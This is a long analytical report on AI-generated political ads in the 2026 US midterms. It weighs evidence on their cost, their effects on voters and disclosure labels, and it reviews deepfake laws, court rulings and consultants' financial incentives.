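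About 208,000 more people voted for mayor than in the 2022 primary, but Pratt received about 14,500 fewer votes than Rick Caruso, who finished second that year with support in many of the same neighborhoods. This makes it unlikely that the videos brought out a huge number of new Pratt voters, though they could have brought out a smaller number. The comparison is imperfect because Caruso was a billionaire who could draw on his fortune and didn't face an incumbent.

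A better test would compare the change in turnout in the city with the change elsewhere in Los Angeles County, where people could see the videos but couldn't vote for mayor. The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Certified Election Results for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026) gives turnout of 37.81 percent for the whole county, which doesn't separate the city from the rest. Even if turnout rose more in the city, the cause could have been Raman's campaign or anger at Bass.

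### What happened to Pratt's support

Pratt gained eight points between the two Berkeley polls, but Raman gained as much without AI videos, so Pratt's rise doesn't show that the videos worked. Both were probably winning over undecided voters who had started to pay attention to the race. Pratt then stayed at 22 percent in four polls taken during May, so there is no sign that his support kept growing as the videos spread.

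Pratt would have struggled in a November runoff too. In the late May Berkeley poll, he trailed Bass by 47 percent to 22 and Raman by 45 to 28 in possible runoffs. Murphy had warned that "the Pratt hype might be bigger than the Pratt support" among the city's voters. Raman defeated Bass in the runoff.

None of this shows that the videos hurt Pratt. Washington Monthly contrasted his share of the vote with Caruso's 36 percent in 2022 and concluded that the videos had done "just the opposite" of giving him a boost, though it acknowledged that one campaign is too little data for sweeping conclusions. The two races differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't support even the narrower claim about Pratt. North argued that Pratt rose because he told a clear story about the fire and the city's failures, and the videos made that story easy to grasp. If so, the videos may have helped him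 a little, but a candidate without such a story shouldn't expect similar videos to attract as much attention.

### Why attention doesn't explain the television buys

Most of the famous Pratt videos spread without paid placement, but sponsors of the ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's October count spent an average of about $620,000 per ad on placement. A sponsor that only wanted a video to go viral could have posted it without buying placement.

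Buying some airtime can help an ad get news coverage. Citizens for Sanity announced that it was spending six figures on its ad with a singing James Talarico, and reporters may take a video more seriously if a group is paying to show it to voters. But once reporters have covered the ad, spending another $500,000 on airtime probably brings little more coverage. Television is also a less convenient way to raise money, because viewers have to pick up a phone or open a website, while people watching online can donate in a few taps.

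Attention is therefore a plausible reason to make cheap online videos, especially for candidates who can raise money nationally. It is a poor explanation for the large television buys. Those sponsors must have expected the ads to affect viewers, or bought the time for another reason, such as a consultant's commission on the purchase.

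## The case against: distrust, backlash and legal risk

Even a cheap AI-generated ad is a bad choice if it loses the sponsor votes or leads to a lawsuit. Julie Sweet, advocacy director of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade group, warned in October that voters' distrust of AI could undermine the efficiency campaigns hope to gain from it. Her remarks appear in Greenwood (2026), *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, an article about a poll the association's foundation commissioned.

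### What voters tell pollsters

The table combines that poll with three that FiftyPlusOne collected in June and one that Rafferty (2026) reported in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marist University | March 2–4 | 85% of Americans think AI-generated political content will spread misinformation about the midterms |
| Siena University and the New York Times | May 11–15 | 35% of registered voters call AI "mostly bad", 16% "mostly good" and 45% neither |
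| Reuters/Ipsos | May 15–18 | 10% say AI has a positive impact on society today |
| AAPC Foundation | Reported October 9 | 95% of likely voters find it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said |
| Scripps News/Talker Research | Published October 14 | 43% of voters say AI ads have fooled them this campaign |

The AAPC Foundation's poll of 1,568 likely voters is the most useful to a campaign because it covered specific uses of AI. Disclosing the use of AI hardly reduced objections. Even with a notice, 93 percent found a fake video of an opponent unacceptable. An AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate was unacceptable to 84 percent without a notice and 80 percent with one. Far fewer objected to AI-written fundraising messages, with 51 percent finding them unacceptable without a notice and 46 percent with one.

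The Scripps figure of 43 percent is harder to interpret. The true share could be higher, because people can only report the fakes they later recognized, but some of the 43 percent may have mistaken a real ad for a fake.

None of these polls shows that a candidate who runs AI-generated ads will lose votes. The questions are about the practice in general, so respondents can call it unacceptable without giving up a candidate they like. An ad loses its sponsor a vote only if a potential supporter sees it, realizes that AI made it, blames the sponsor, and cares enough to switch or stay home. Campaigns keep running attack ads even though voters have long told pollsters that they dislike them.

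The answers may also depend on whose campaign people have in mind. *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (University at Albany, 2026) describes Seulki Lee-Geiller's research on how views of election fairness and trust change with the party that voters believe is using AI.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) measured both how much people dislike campaigns' use of AI and whether they punish campaigns for it. The study surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 ways that campaigns use AI. About 68 percent said that deepfakes attacking an opponent violated campaign norms, and 57 percent said that even benign deepfakes did.

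An experiment in June 2024 included 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read a short text about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read one about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side were more likely to see a violation of norms, but they didn't rate their party any lower than the control group did. Independents didn't significantly change their ratings of either party. Equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is small enough to dismiss, ruled out substantial shifts in every group.

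This is good evidence against a large backlash, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or one against a single candidate. The researchers measured opinions of parties, and a voter can think less of one Republican candidate without thinking less of the Republican Party. Each comparison involved about 500 people per group, too few to detect a one-point drop. The participants also read a description instead of watching an ad, which Jungherr and colleagues say may understate the effect of repeated exposure to vivid material.

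### Experiments with disclosure labels

The best-known evidence of a penalty comes from a 2024 experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Scott Brennen, who led it, described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for fictional county commission candidates. Each ad had the AI label required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or no label, and the candidate appeared to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. They then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy.

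The labels hurt the candidate who used AI. When an attack ad had no label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label significantly lowered their opinion of the attacker but didn't change their opinion of the target. Brennen said his team hadn't expected this.

The effects were "honestly pretty small," partly because many people missed the labels. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that the study had a thousand participants and that as many as 37 percent did not recall seeing any language about AI.

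People gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and nonpartisan candidates, but not necessarily to those of the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Brennen argued that this makes the penalty more important than its size suggests, because ads do more to mobilize supporters and raise money than to convert opponents. The finding about parties is less certain than the overall result. If the researchers split a thousand people evenly among the three label conditions and three kinds of candidate, each combination had only about 110 people, or about 220 ad ratings.

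The penalty was probably larger in this study than it would be in a Senate race, because participants knew nothing about the candidates beyond what was in the ads, so the label was much of the information they had. In a general election, a Republican who trusts the Republican candidate a little less will usually still vote for them. The penalty is more dangerous in a primary, where that voter can choose another Republican.

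A later experiment by the AAPC Foundation separated the effect of the label from the effect of the AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate. One used no AI, and the other used the same script with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. The researchers showed each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded viewers' reactions moment by moment.

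Approval of the message "declined sharply" when the AI notice appeared, and viewers grew more skeptical even if the ad contained no AI. They also paid closer attention. A notice in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the notice when it was in small type. Viewers who were more familiar with technology reacted less. The article does not give the number of viewers or the size of the drop, so the result is hard to compare with the effect of an average ad. Consultants also have an interest in showing that labeling laws do harm, although a bipartisan group of practitioners worked on the study.

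Studies of written material have found weaker effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate, but the researchers concluded that the broader effects were limited. Making the use of AI more prominent reduced the harm, whereas in the AAPC Foundation's study larger type increased it. People may distrust a notice more when it interrupts an ad than when it introduces an article, but no one has tested that explanation.

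*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) comes closest to measuring what a campaign cares about. Its 1,601 participants read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the AI label did not significantly change how far the messages moved their opinions. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, which could matter in a midterm, when they make up a large share of voters. But this was the only clear difference among the five characteristics the researchers checked, and it was barely statistically significant.

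These results are compatible, because people can trust a candidate less after seeing a label and still accept the argument in the ad. The experiments in which labels did harm mostly measured trust and approval, while the one that measured persuasion found no significant loss. But that experiment had only roughly 500 people per label, so it could easily have missed a loss of a point or two.

### When the ad has no label

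In the New York University experiment, the penalty disappeared when ads had no label, because viewers seldom realized that AI was involved. Viewers who saw no label, or saw Michigan's, which refers to manipulation "by technical means," generally attributed what they saw to things like video editing. Viewers in the Ipsos study of consumer ads also seldom recognized AI.

Sponsors therefore have a reason not to label their ads, and most ads in the October count had no label. But reporters or the opponent can still reveal that an unlabeled ad was made with AI. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), James Talarico's campaign said his opponents were distorting his likeness because they couldn't defeat him on the merits. It is unclear how much such an accusation hurts the sponsor. The closest evidence is the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, whose participants learned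 about the deception from a text, and it suggests that the harm is small.

Realistic deepfakes also seem to hurt their targets. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake videos on 2,085 people. The videos, which implied a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice, did substantial damage to the politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks reduced the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) described another study in which deepfakes lowered support for the target even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. In that study, fact checks did not fully repair the harm.

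The New York University team found that an AI label hurt an ad's sponsor but did not help its target. This weakens one version of the backfire argument, FiftyPlusOne's suggestion that an AI-generated ad of Talarico could help him by making voters more skeptical of the accusation in it.

In a two-candidate race, a deepfake helps its sponsor if it lowers the target's support more than the sponsor's own. If the target loses one point and the sponsor loses 0.4, the sponsor still gains 0.6 points on the target. In a three-candidate primary, both can lose support to the third candidate.

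### Doubt about real footage

Many scholars worry less about harm to either candidate than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that this is a bigger worry than people being duped. Scholars often call this advantage the "liar's dividend." A candidate filmed taking a bribe can say that AI made the video, and the claim becomes more plausible as voters see more fakes.

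Katie Sanders, PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, told The Texas Tribune that people who feel they can't believe what they see may become inclined to believe nothing. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

The argument that AI-generated ads are eroding trust in real footage is reasonable, but it rests mostly on expert opinion. Some participants in the Utah Valley University experiment called real videos deepfakes, which is some evidence that people already doubt real footage. But the study asked them to judge authenticity, and the result doesn't show that campaign ads had made them suspicious.

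A single campaign suffers very little of this harm. If a sponsor had withdrawn its ad, voters would still have seen the other 219 on the October list, along with every AI video that nobody paid to promote. Any loss of trust also affects people in other states and in later elections, while the campaign closes after election day. The sponsor may benefit, since its own candidate can use the same excuse if embarrassing footage appears. National party committees and consultants have more reason to care, because they will be making ads again in 2028.

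Jungherr and colleagues measured another harm that campaigns pass on to others. In one of their experiments, 38 percent of people who had read about campaigns using AI to deceive supported an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI systems, compared with 29 percent of the control group. Such a halt would hurt companies that make AI. The researchers concluded that parties can "offload the social costs" of deception while keeping any advantage it brings.

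Some of the damage falls on the sponsor. Ken Paxton's ad used an AI-generated Talarico to deliver remarks based on real ones but changed some of the wording, so Talarico's defenders could talk about the fake instead of the remarks. Kreps thought Paxton would probably have done better to use the real quotations alone. Her advice applies whenever a campaign has real footage or a real quotation that is damaging enough, because a deepfake may be funnier but gives the opponent something to deny.

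### The law in 2026

No federal law required a disclosure label on AI-generated political ads in 2026. In October, Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed requiring one on ads with simulated or altered video or audio of candidates, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. The label would be either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol like the copyright sign with "AI" inside.

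Most of the law is therefore state law, and counts of the states with such laws range from 26 to 33. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* counts 26, based on laws enacted from 2019 to 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* listed 28 on January 9, 2026. The *Tracker* from the advocacy group Public Citizen, updated on June 15, lists 33. The last two counts differ because Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted their first such laws in 2026.

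A court struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025, which leaves 31 of those 33. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists 31 states as of July, but its list differs because it includes states where courts have blocked the law. In June, FiftyPlusOne cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 29.

*What the laws cover*

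Most of the states allow deepfakes with a label. MultiState lists four that ban deceptive political deepfakes even when they are labeled, including Texas, Minnesota and Maryland. Minnesota's ban applies to unauthorized deepfakes circulated to injure a candidate or influence an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

According to FiftyPlusOne, the typical law applies only to ads that show a candidate doing or saying something they did not, and often only if the sponsor means to harm a candidate. A generated crowd or a synthetic narrator would usually need no label. Florida's law is broader and covers all uses of generative AI in political ads. The California Legislature's *CA AB2355* requires political committees to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," but leaving them out is not a misdemeanor under the bill.

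Many laws also apply only shortly before an election. The most common period is 90 days, which in 2026 began on August 5. Texas's ban covers 30 days, so it began on October 4 for the general election. Citizens for Sanity announced its ad with a singing Talarico on June 9, almost five months before the election. Zelly Martin, a communication professor at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the ban applied.

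Still, a 30-day ban covers the last month before an election, when airtime is most valuable because persuasion fades quickly. A sponsor who obeys the Texas law can use a deepfake to get attention in June but needs a different ad in October. A separate Texas bill to require disclosure of AI in political ads passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate.

*Court rulings and enforcement*

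Courts have been skeptical of the stricter laws. In 2024 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against much of California's AB 2839, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire. After Elon Musk's X Corp. challenged a second California law, which required social media platforms to block political deepfakes, a court blocked that law too. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to the lack of exemptions for satire. The R Street Institute, a think tank, has argued that the first California ruling leaves the bans in Texas and Minnesota vulnerable to legal challenge too.

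On paper, a sponsor who breaks a valid deepfake law can face penalties ranging from small fines to felony charges and jail. Violating the Texas ban is a Class A misdemeanor. In most states, a candidate who appears in a deepfake can also sue to have the sponsor take it down, according to Wiley Rein.

The clearest attempt at enforcement in 2026 was a complaint by New York Democrats, who asked election officials to investigate an AI-generated ad from a Republican campaign for governor, saying it lacked the required label. The Republican replied that the ad was satire, Axios reported. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* noted in November that there had not yet been enough litigation under these laws to establish which uses they cover. The lawsuits in California and Hawaii challenged the laws themselves.

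The same study found little sign that the laws reduce campaigns' use of AI. It used detection software on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Candidates in states with a law used modestly less AI in federal races, but not in state or municipal ones, and there was no measurable difference overall. The laws may still deter deepfakes, because a candidate who drops a planned deepfake but keeps using AI to write emails would look much the same in the data.

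*Platform rules*

Online platforms have their own rules, which can apply in states without a disclosure law. Most social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, have disclosure requirements for political ads, according to Wiley Rein. Instagram also automatically labels images made with certain AI tools, and a YouTube video of Jasmine Crockett and Donald Trump as babies carried the notice "Altered or synthetic content." If a sponsor leaves out a label to avoid the penalty that comes with it, the platform may still add one.

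### What the rules add to the cost of an ad

The direct cost of following these laws is small for a large campaign but can be large relative to a local campaign's savings. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour and needs three hours to check an AI-generated ad against one state's law. That $1,500 would be about 3 percent of the $45,000 a Senate campaign might save on production, but half of the $3,000 a local candidate saves by making a $2,000 AI ad instead of a $5,000 conventional one. A group that posts a nearly free video, as the Loudoun County Republicans did, would pay more for the lawyer than for the ad and will probably skip the review.

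A lawsuit would be more expensive, but few sponsors face one. If defending a suit cost $50,000 and one ad in 50 led to a suit, the average cost would be $1,000 per ad. That is probably too high, because at that rate the ads in the October count would have led to four or five suits.

The label could hurt a campaign much more than the legal fees. In the earlier break-even example, a Senate campaign could accept an AI-generated ad that was 7 percent less effective. For an average ad tested in a survey, that means losing less than one viewer in a thousand. If a label put off one potential supporter in every thousand viewers, the campaign would lose more votes than it gained from the extra airtime.

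This is the most persuasive argument for well-funded campaigns to cut back. AI saves them little compared with what they spend on airtime, so a penalty far too small for any of these experiments to detect would cancel out that saving. The argument applies mainly to ads that need a label, such as deepfakes of an opponent. A campaign that generates only background scenery usually doesn't need a label, and viewers are unlikely to notice the AI.

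### The reply from those who use the ads

Sponsors of AI-generated ads can answer that much of this criticism is about deception, and that obvious satire deceives nobody. Few people would think that Talarico really put on a dress and sang about gender transitions, or that Spencer Pratt was Batman. State laws typically exempt satire for this reason. The AAPC Foundation asked about a video of an opponent saying something they never said, without distinguishing parody from realistic forgery, so some of the 95 percent who objected may not object to parody.

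Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for the real thing because they are busy and scrolling quickly. AI disclosures may also come too late. Paxton's ad of John Cornyn dancing with Crockett disclosed its use of AI only at the end.

Satire can also mislead people who know the video is fake. The singing Talarico lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favorite things, but the real Talarico said in June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that negative feelings about a public figure can persist even when people know an ad is synthetic. Sponsors of attack ads presumably want those feelings to last, so this is a better argument for regulating the ads than for campaigns to stop using them.

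The second reply is that a small penalty may be worth accepting. By the earlier break-even calculation, that is most likely for a local campaign that would otherwise spend much of its budget on filming, or couldn't film at all. A Senate campaign can tolerate only a smaller penalty.

Campaigns seem to fear a penalty less than they once did. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a research and advocacy group, which found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. Isabel Linzer, an analyst there, said in June that Trump's regular use of AI imagery had helped make it normal. If she's right, sponsors of AI ads stood out less in 2026 than in 2024, and the penalty may have been smaller than the older experiments suggest.

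## What campaign professionals say they will do

Few campaign professionals have said publicly since November 3 whether they will make AI-generated ads again. NPR reported that the ads are likely to stay. Most other statements from the industry were made before the vote, and many are about AI in general rather than ads.

### Before the election: ads

Before the 2026 midterms, strategists and ad makers mostly explained why campaigns were using AI-generated ads and said little about later elections. But their reasons would apply just as well in 2028.

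Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS in 2025 that AI might appeal most to small campaigns that need a lot of digital ads but lack "a $200,000 production budget."

Another reason was attention. Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* quoted an ad maker who said that AI-generated ads vary in quality but "the media loves to cover it," and that most press is good press. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, had released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, appears to say he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Democrats and some Republicans criticized it, but it got national news coverage. The Social Science Research Council, a research nonprofit, described a group of earlier campaigns whose AI efforts also got wide coverage, and all of those campaigns lost.

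Some professionals were wary of deepfakes. In April, operatives told Axios that such ads could annoy voters tired of AI "slop" or make the sponsor look dishonest. In October, after the AAPC Foundation's poll found that voters overwhelmingly rejected fake videos of opponents, Sweet summed up the voters' message as "Don't use AI to deceive me or dupe me," according to Greenwood. These concerns give campaigns a reason to avoid deepfakes, but campaigns could still use many other kinds of AI-generated ads.

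Campaigns' actions are more informative than their statements. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). His campaign could have stopped at any point, which suggests it thought the ads were worth the trouble.

### Before the election: other uses of AI

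Surveys of consultants mostly cover AI in general. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an online survey run by a group of newsletter authors and consultants. The respondents were 68 campaign professionals, with roughly equal shares from each party.

| Answer | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|
| Use AI daily or at least several times a week | 87% |
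| Use it to increase production | 77% |
| Say AI will be essential to compete in the next cycle or two | 74% |
| Use it for research and news monitoring | about two-thirds |
| Use it to draft copy | 59% |
| Are at least somewhat concerned about voter backlash | 59% |
| Use it to generate ad creative | 53% |
| Have no AI policy | 33% |
| Use it for voter targeting | 23% |

The closest figure to a forecast is the 74 percent who call AI essential, but a consultant who uses AI only to summarize the news could have given the same answer. The 53 percent who use it for ads are about 36 people. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 points, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do.

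Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organizers, told Greenwood that campaigns were "mainly using it for behind the scenes stuff." In KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Matt Lusty, founding partner of the firm Election Hive, gave similar examples, including speech drafts, social media statements and research on opponents.

The AAPC's own survey showed a larger increase, with 83 percent of political professionals using AI for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Greenwood doesn't say how many people answered.

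A Republican operative described the most specific plan for a new use, telling Axios that AI agents would soon phone voters and try to persuade them. The federal rule requiring consent for calls with artificial voices would limit this. Republican strategists were also using Aaru, a company that builds AI stand-ins for groups of voters, to predict how people would respond to ads.

### After the election

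The only detailed statement from an ad maker is an essay that Trent Wisecup, whose firm made the "Name That Nancy" ad, wrote a week after the vote. It is about using AI for scripts and testing rather than for footage. Wisecup promises never again to plan the messages for a big campaign without first testing them on a panel of simulated voters. The panel has two members, a man and a woman typical of the voters the candidate needs, with AI-generated portraits. Wisecup says their insights rival those of the best focus groups he has attended, but he offers no comparison with real voters.

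This is a firm commitment to AI, but Wisecup could keep it and still film every ad. The essay also advertises his services, since he says his creativity and experience make his results unique.

Republicans have said more about why they lost. *Trump's midterm strategist outlines what Republicans need to change* (Sanders, 2026) reports that James Blair, who designed Donald Trump's midterm strategy, wrote that tactics had "little to no bearing" on the results. His argument would apply to AI-generated ads as much as to the party's other tactics, though he wasn't discussing AI. More professionals may speak at the Campaigns & Elections conference on the election, scheduled for December 8.

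### Why the parties differ

The White House regularly posted AI-generated material that praised Trump and mocked his critics, and Axios reported that this set the tone for the Republican Party. When Ossoff's campaign called the Collins ad deceptive, Collins replied that his team was "doing it just like the White House." By April, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads attacking Democrats, including one in the style of a video game.

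Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about their own jobs. The Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told Axios that many in the party used AI but that Democrats were more often skeptical of it than Republicans. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official explained that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and said staff use of AI had risen under the policy.

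These limits apply to the committee's staff, and other Democrats made their own choices. In the survey of 68 professionals, 82 percent of the Democrats named Claude as their preferred model.

Democrats hold back from using AI much more in ads than in their other work. In an AAPC survey in March, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. The gap was much wider in the October count of AI-generated ads, which included almost seven Republican ads for each Democratic one. Concerns about privacy and jobs can't easily explain this difference, because they also apply to AI used in the office.

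The better explanation is that Democrats were campaigning against AI. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project said that using AI is a greater risk to Democrats' reputations because they are calling for its regulation, according to Raw Story. In Ohio, the Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent for supporting data centers. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that James Talarico ran an ad in Texas labeled "Made by humans, not AI" and said in another that he didn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." After that, it would have been awkward for Talarico to use AI even to generate a background.

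### Whether Democrats will follow

Michael Franz, Ridout's co-director, thinks Democrats may eventually find AI-generated ads too compelling to ignore. He got the idea from a Republican super PAC's ad that shows an AI-generated Brown as a guest who won't leave a birthday party. In *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026), Franz says that persuasion often depends on an ad's "emotional punch" and that AI offers creative ways to provide it.

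Within a few seconds, the ad makes its point about a politician seeking to return to Washington. But Franz was giving his impression of it, and Hewitt and colleagues found little consistent evidence that theories about emotion predict which ads persuade.

Democrats' statements leave open whether they will use AI-generated ads in 2028. One Democrat told Tech Times UK in October, "Right now, Democrats are focused on winning on our values."

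Their policy message points more clearly toward continued restraint. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats began a $4 million ad buy in the last week of the campaign to test how voters in four swing House districts would respond to ads about AI anxiety. A day later, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described the party turning that anxiety into a theme for the presidential race. Ten days after the vote, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) reported that a Democratic group was looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028.

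Democrats also did very well in 2026 while running few AI-generated ads. They therefore have no obvious reason to run more, although their success doesn't show that running few helped.

The structure of the consulting business may slow Democrats down too. *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants* (Martin and Peskowitz) confirmed that most consulting firms work for only one party. A technique can therefore spread quickly among Republican campaigns that share a firm, while Democrats see only the finished ads. Technology gaps between the parties can last a long time. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites the one between ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, and WinRed, its Republican counterpart.

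Democrats will probably use more AI where viewers won't notice it, especially in local campaigns that can't afford to film. Deepfakes of opponents seem less likely to catch on. They would be particularly risky in the 2028 presidential primaries, where rivals promising to regulate AI could attack any Democrat who used one.

### How consultants earn their money

Media consultants make ads, buy airtime for them, or both. In the survey that Martin and Peskowitz cite, consultants were most commonly paid a percentage of the client's spending. Forty-four percent often charged a flat fee, 35 percent often had a bonus for winning, and only 6 percent often worked for fees that depended on victory. Most consultants get paid whether or not their clients win, although they want to win and a winning record attracts clients.

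*AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (Davis Vanguard, 2026) quotes an industry critic who put the usual commission on ad placement at 15 percent. Clients pay more than that in total. Martin and Peskowitz compared what campaigns paid 297 media firms from 2010 to 2014 with Nielsen's estimates of what their airtime cost. Candidates paid $1.41 to $1.44 for each additional dollar of airtime, and political action committees, including super PACs, paid $2.51 to $2.69. Republican candidates paid about 30 cents more per dollar than Democratic candidates.

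The extra money covers staff and production as well as profit. These figures probably overstate the markup, because the Nielsen data omit cable ads, while payments to the firms could include money for them. Walsh (2019) reported that consultants kept about $780 million of the $2.6 billion congressional candidates spent on media in 2018. A markup of 43 cents would produce almost exactly that share, so Walsh's figure may be the same estimate applied to a later year rather than separate evidence.

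How AI affects a consultant's income depends on who gets the savings. Suppose a Senate campaign has $620,000 for an ad, and its consultant earns 15 percent of placement spending. The consultant's firm spends $40,000 to make a filmed ad and charges $50,000. An AI-generated ad costs the firm $4,000 to make, and at the same 20 percent margin, the firm charges $5,000. The margin is an assumption, but a different one wouldn't change the comparison much.

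| Arrangement | Earned on production | Earned on placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed ad | $10,000 | $85,500 | $95,500 |
| AI-generated ad, firm still charges $50,000 | $46,000 | $85,500 | $131,500 |
| AI-generated ad for $5,000, savings go to airtime | $1,000 | $92,250 | $93,250 |
| AI-generated ad for $5,000, campaign spends the savings elsewhere | $1,000 | $85,500 | $86,500 |
| Campaign makes the ad itself for $5,000, savings go to airtime | $0 | $92,250 | $92,250 |

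Consultants gain a lot only if they can still charge the old price. If they pass on the savings, they lose most of their production income and depend on the client to buy more airtime. They therefore have no reason to suggest that the campaign spend the $45,000 on canvassers instead. Martin and Peskowitz point out that a conflict of interest can affect strategy even when nobody intends to work against the client.

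Clients will probably get better at bargaining as they learn what AI costs. Martin and Peskowitz compared the same candidates across elections and found that markups were 37.9 percent lower once a candidate had run before. Outside groups may learn more slowly, because the strategists who run them sometimes have a financial interest in the firms they hire and no candidate controls the spending.

Some in the business expect AI to disrupt these arrangements. Campaigns & Elections' *How Tech, Money and Culture Are Shaping the Future of Politics* suggests that automation could push firms to look for alternatives to commissions. Digiday's *As AI alters cost of creative, indie agencies review how they charge* describes a similar problem that commercial agencies already face, the threat that clients will take more creative work in-house. Political firms are better protected for now because they also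 buy the airtime. In the years Martin and Peskowitz studied, candidates placed less than 1 percent of their television spending directly.

These incentives fit the professionals' claim that AI saves money, but the savings may not reach the campaigns. The incentives also don't explain Blakeman's frequent posts or the Loudoun County Republicans' homemade videos, which involved little or no airtime from which anyone could take a percentage.

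### Why campaigns copy each other and learn slowly

Copying a rival protects the people who run a campaign. If they lose without using AI-generated ads, donors may ask why they ignored a tool that everyone else was using, whereas if they lose after using them, AI is one of many possible causes. A campaign manager can have good reason to copy an inexpensive technique that does nothing for the candidate.

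Some apparent imitation also comes from one firm selling the same idea to several clients. Most consulting firms work on several campaigns in each election, and Martin and Peskowitz cite research showing that consultants measurably influence what their clients' ads say.

Campaigns that rely on election results will correct these habits very slowly. Suppose an ad campaign improves a House candidate's margin by 0.4 points, as in the earlier example of 700 persuaded voters, and margins typically differ from expectations by five points for other reasons. If campaigns decided by coin toss whether to run the ads, it would take about 4,900 races, or more than 20 years of House elections, to detect the effect reliably, using the same method as the earlier power calculations. Finding out whether AI-generated ads work better or worse than filmed ones would take far longer, because the difference would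 be smaller.

Professionals therefore rely on other signs of success. Wisecup gave Gemini 125 of his award-winning ads to teach it what "the marketplace rewards" with big wins and prestigious awards. But award judges can see how well an ad was made, usually without knowing how many votes it won, and a good candidate can win despite a bad ad.

Blair's explanation of the Republican defeat shows how little a campaign may learn even from a clear result. He wrote that tactics deserve scrutiny in close elections, "but this was not close." Blair has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may well be right, since national swings are much larger than the effects of ads. After a landslide, the losers can reasonably blame the national mood, and the winners have little reason to ask which of their ads were useless. Both sides would need experiments to learn much, and Martin and Peskowitz's findings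 suggest that the consultants best placed to run them have a financial interest in the results.

Television advertising is the closest precedent for a technique that campaigns kept using despite doubts about its effects. About a decade ago, the political scientist Adam Sheingate argued that television remained most campaigns' largest expense because candidates thought they needed it and it was consultants' most reliable source of revenue, according to Election Law Blog's *Adam Sheingate NYT oped*. He described the effects of television ads as uncertain and often short-lived.

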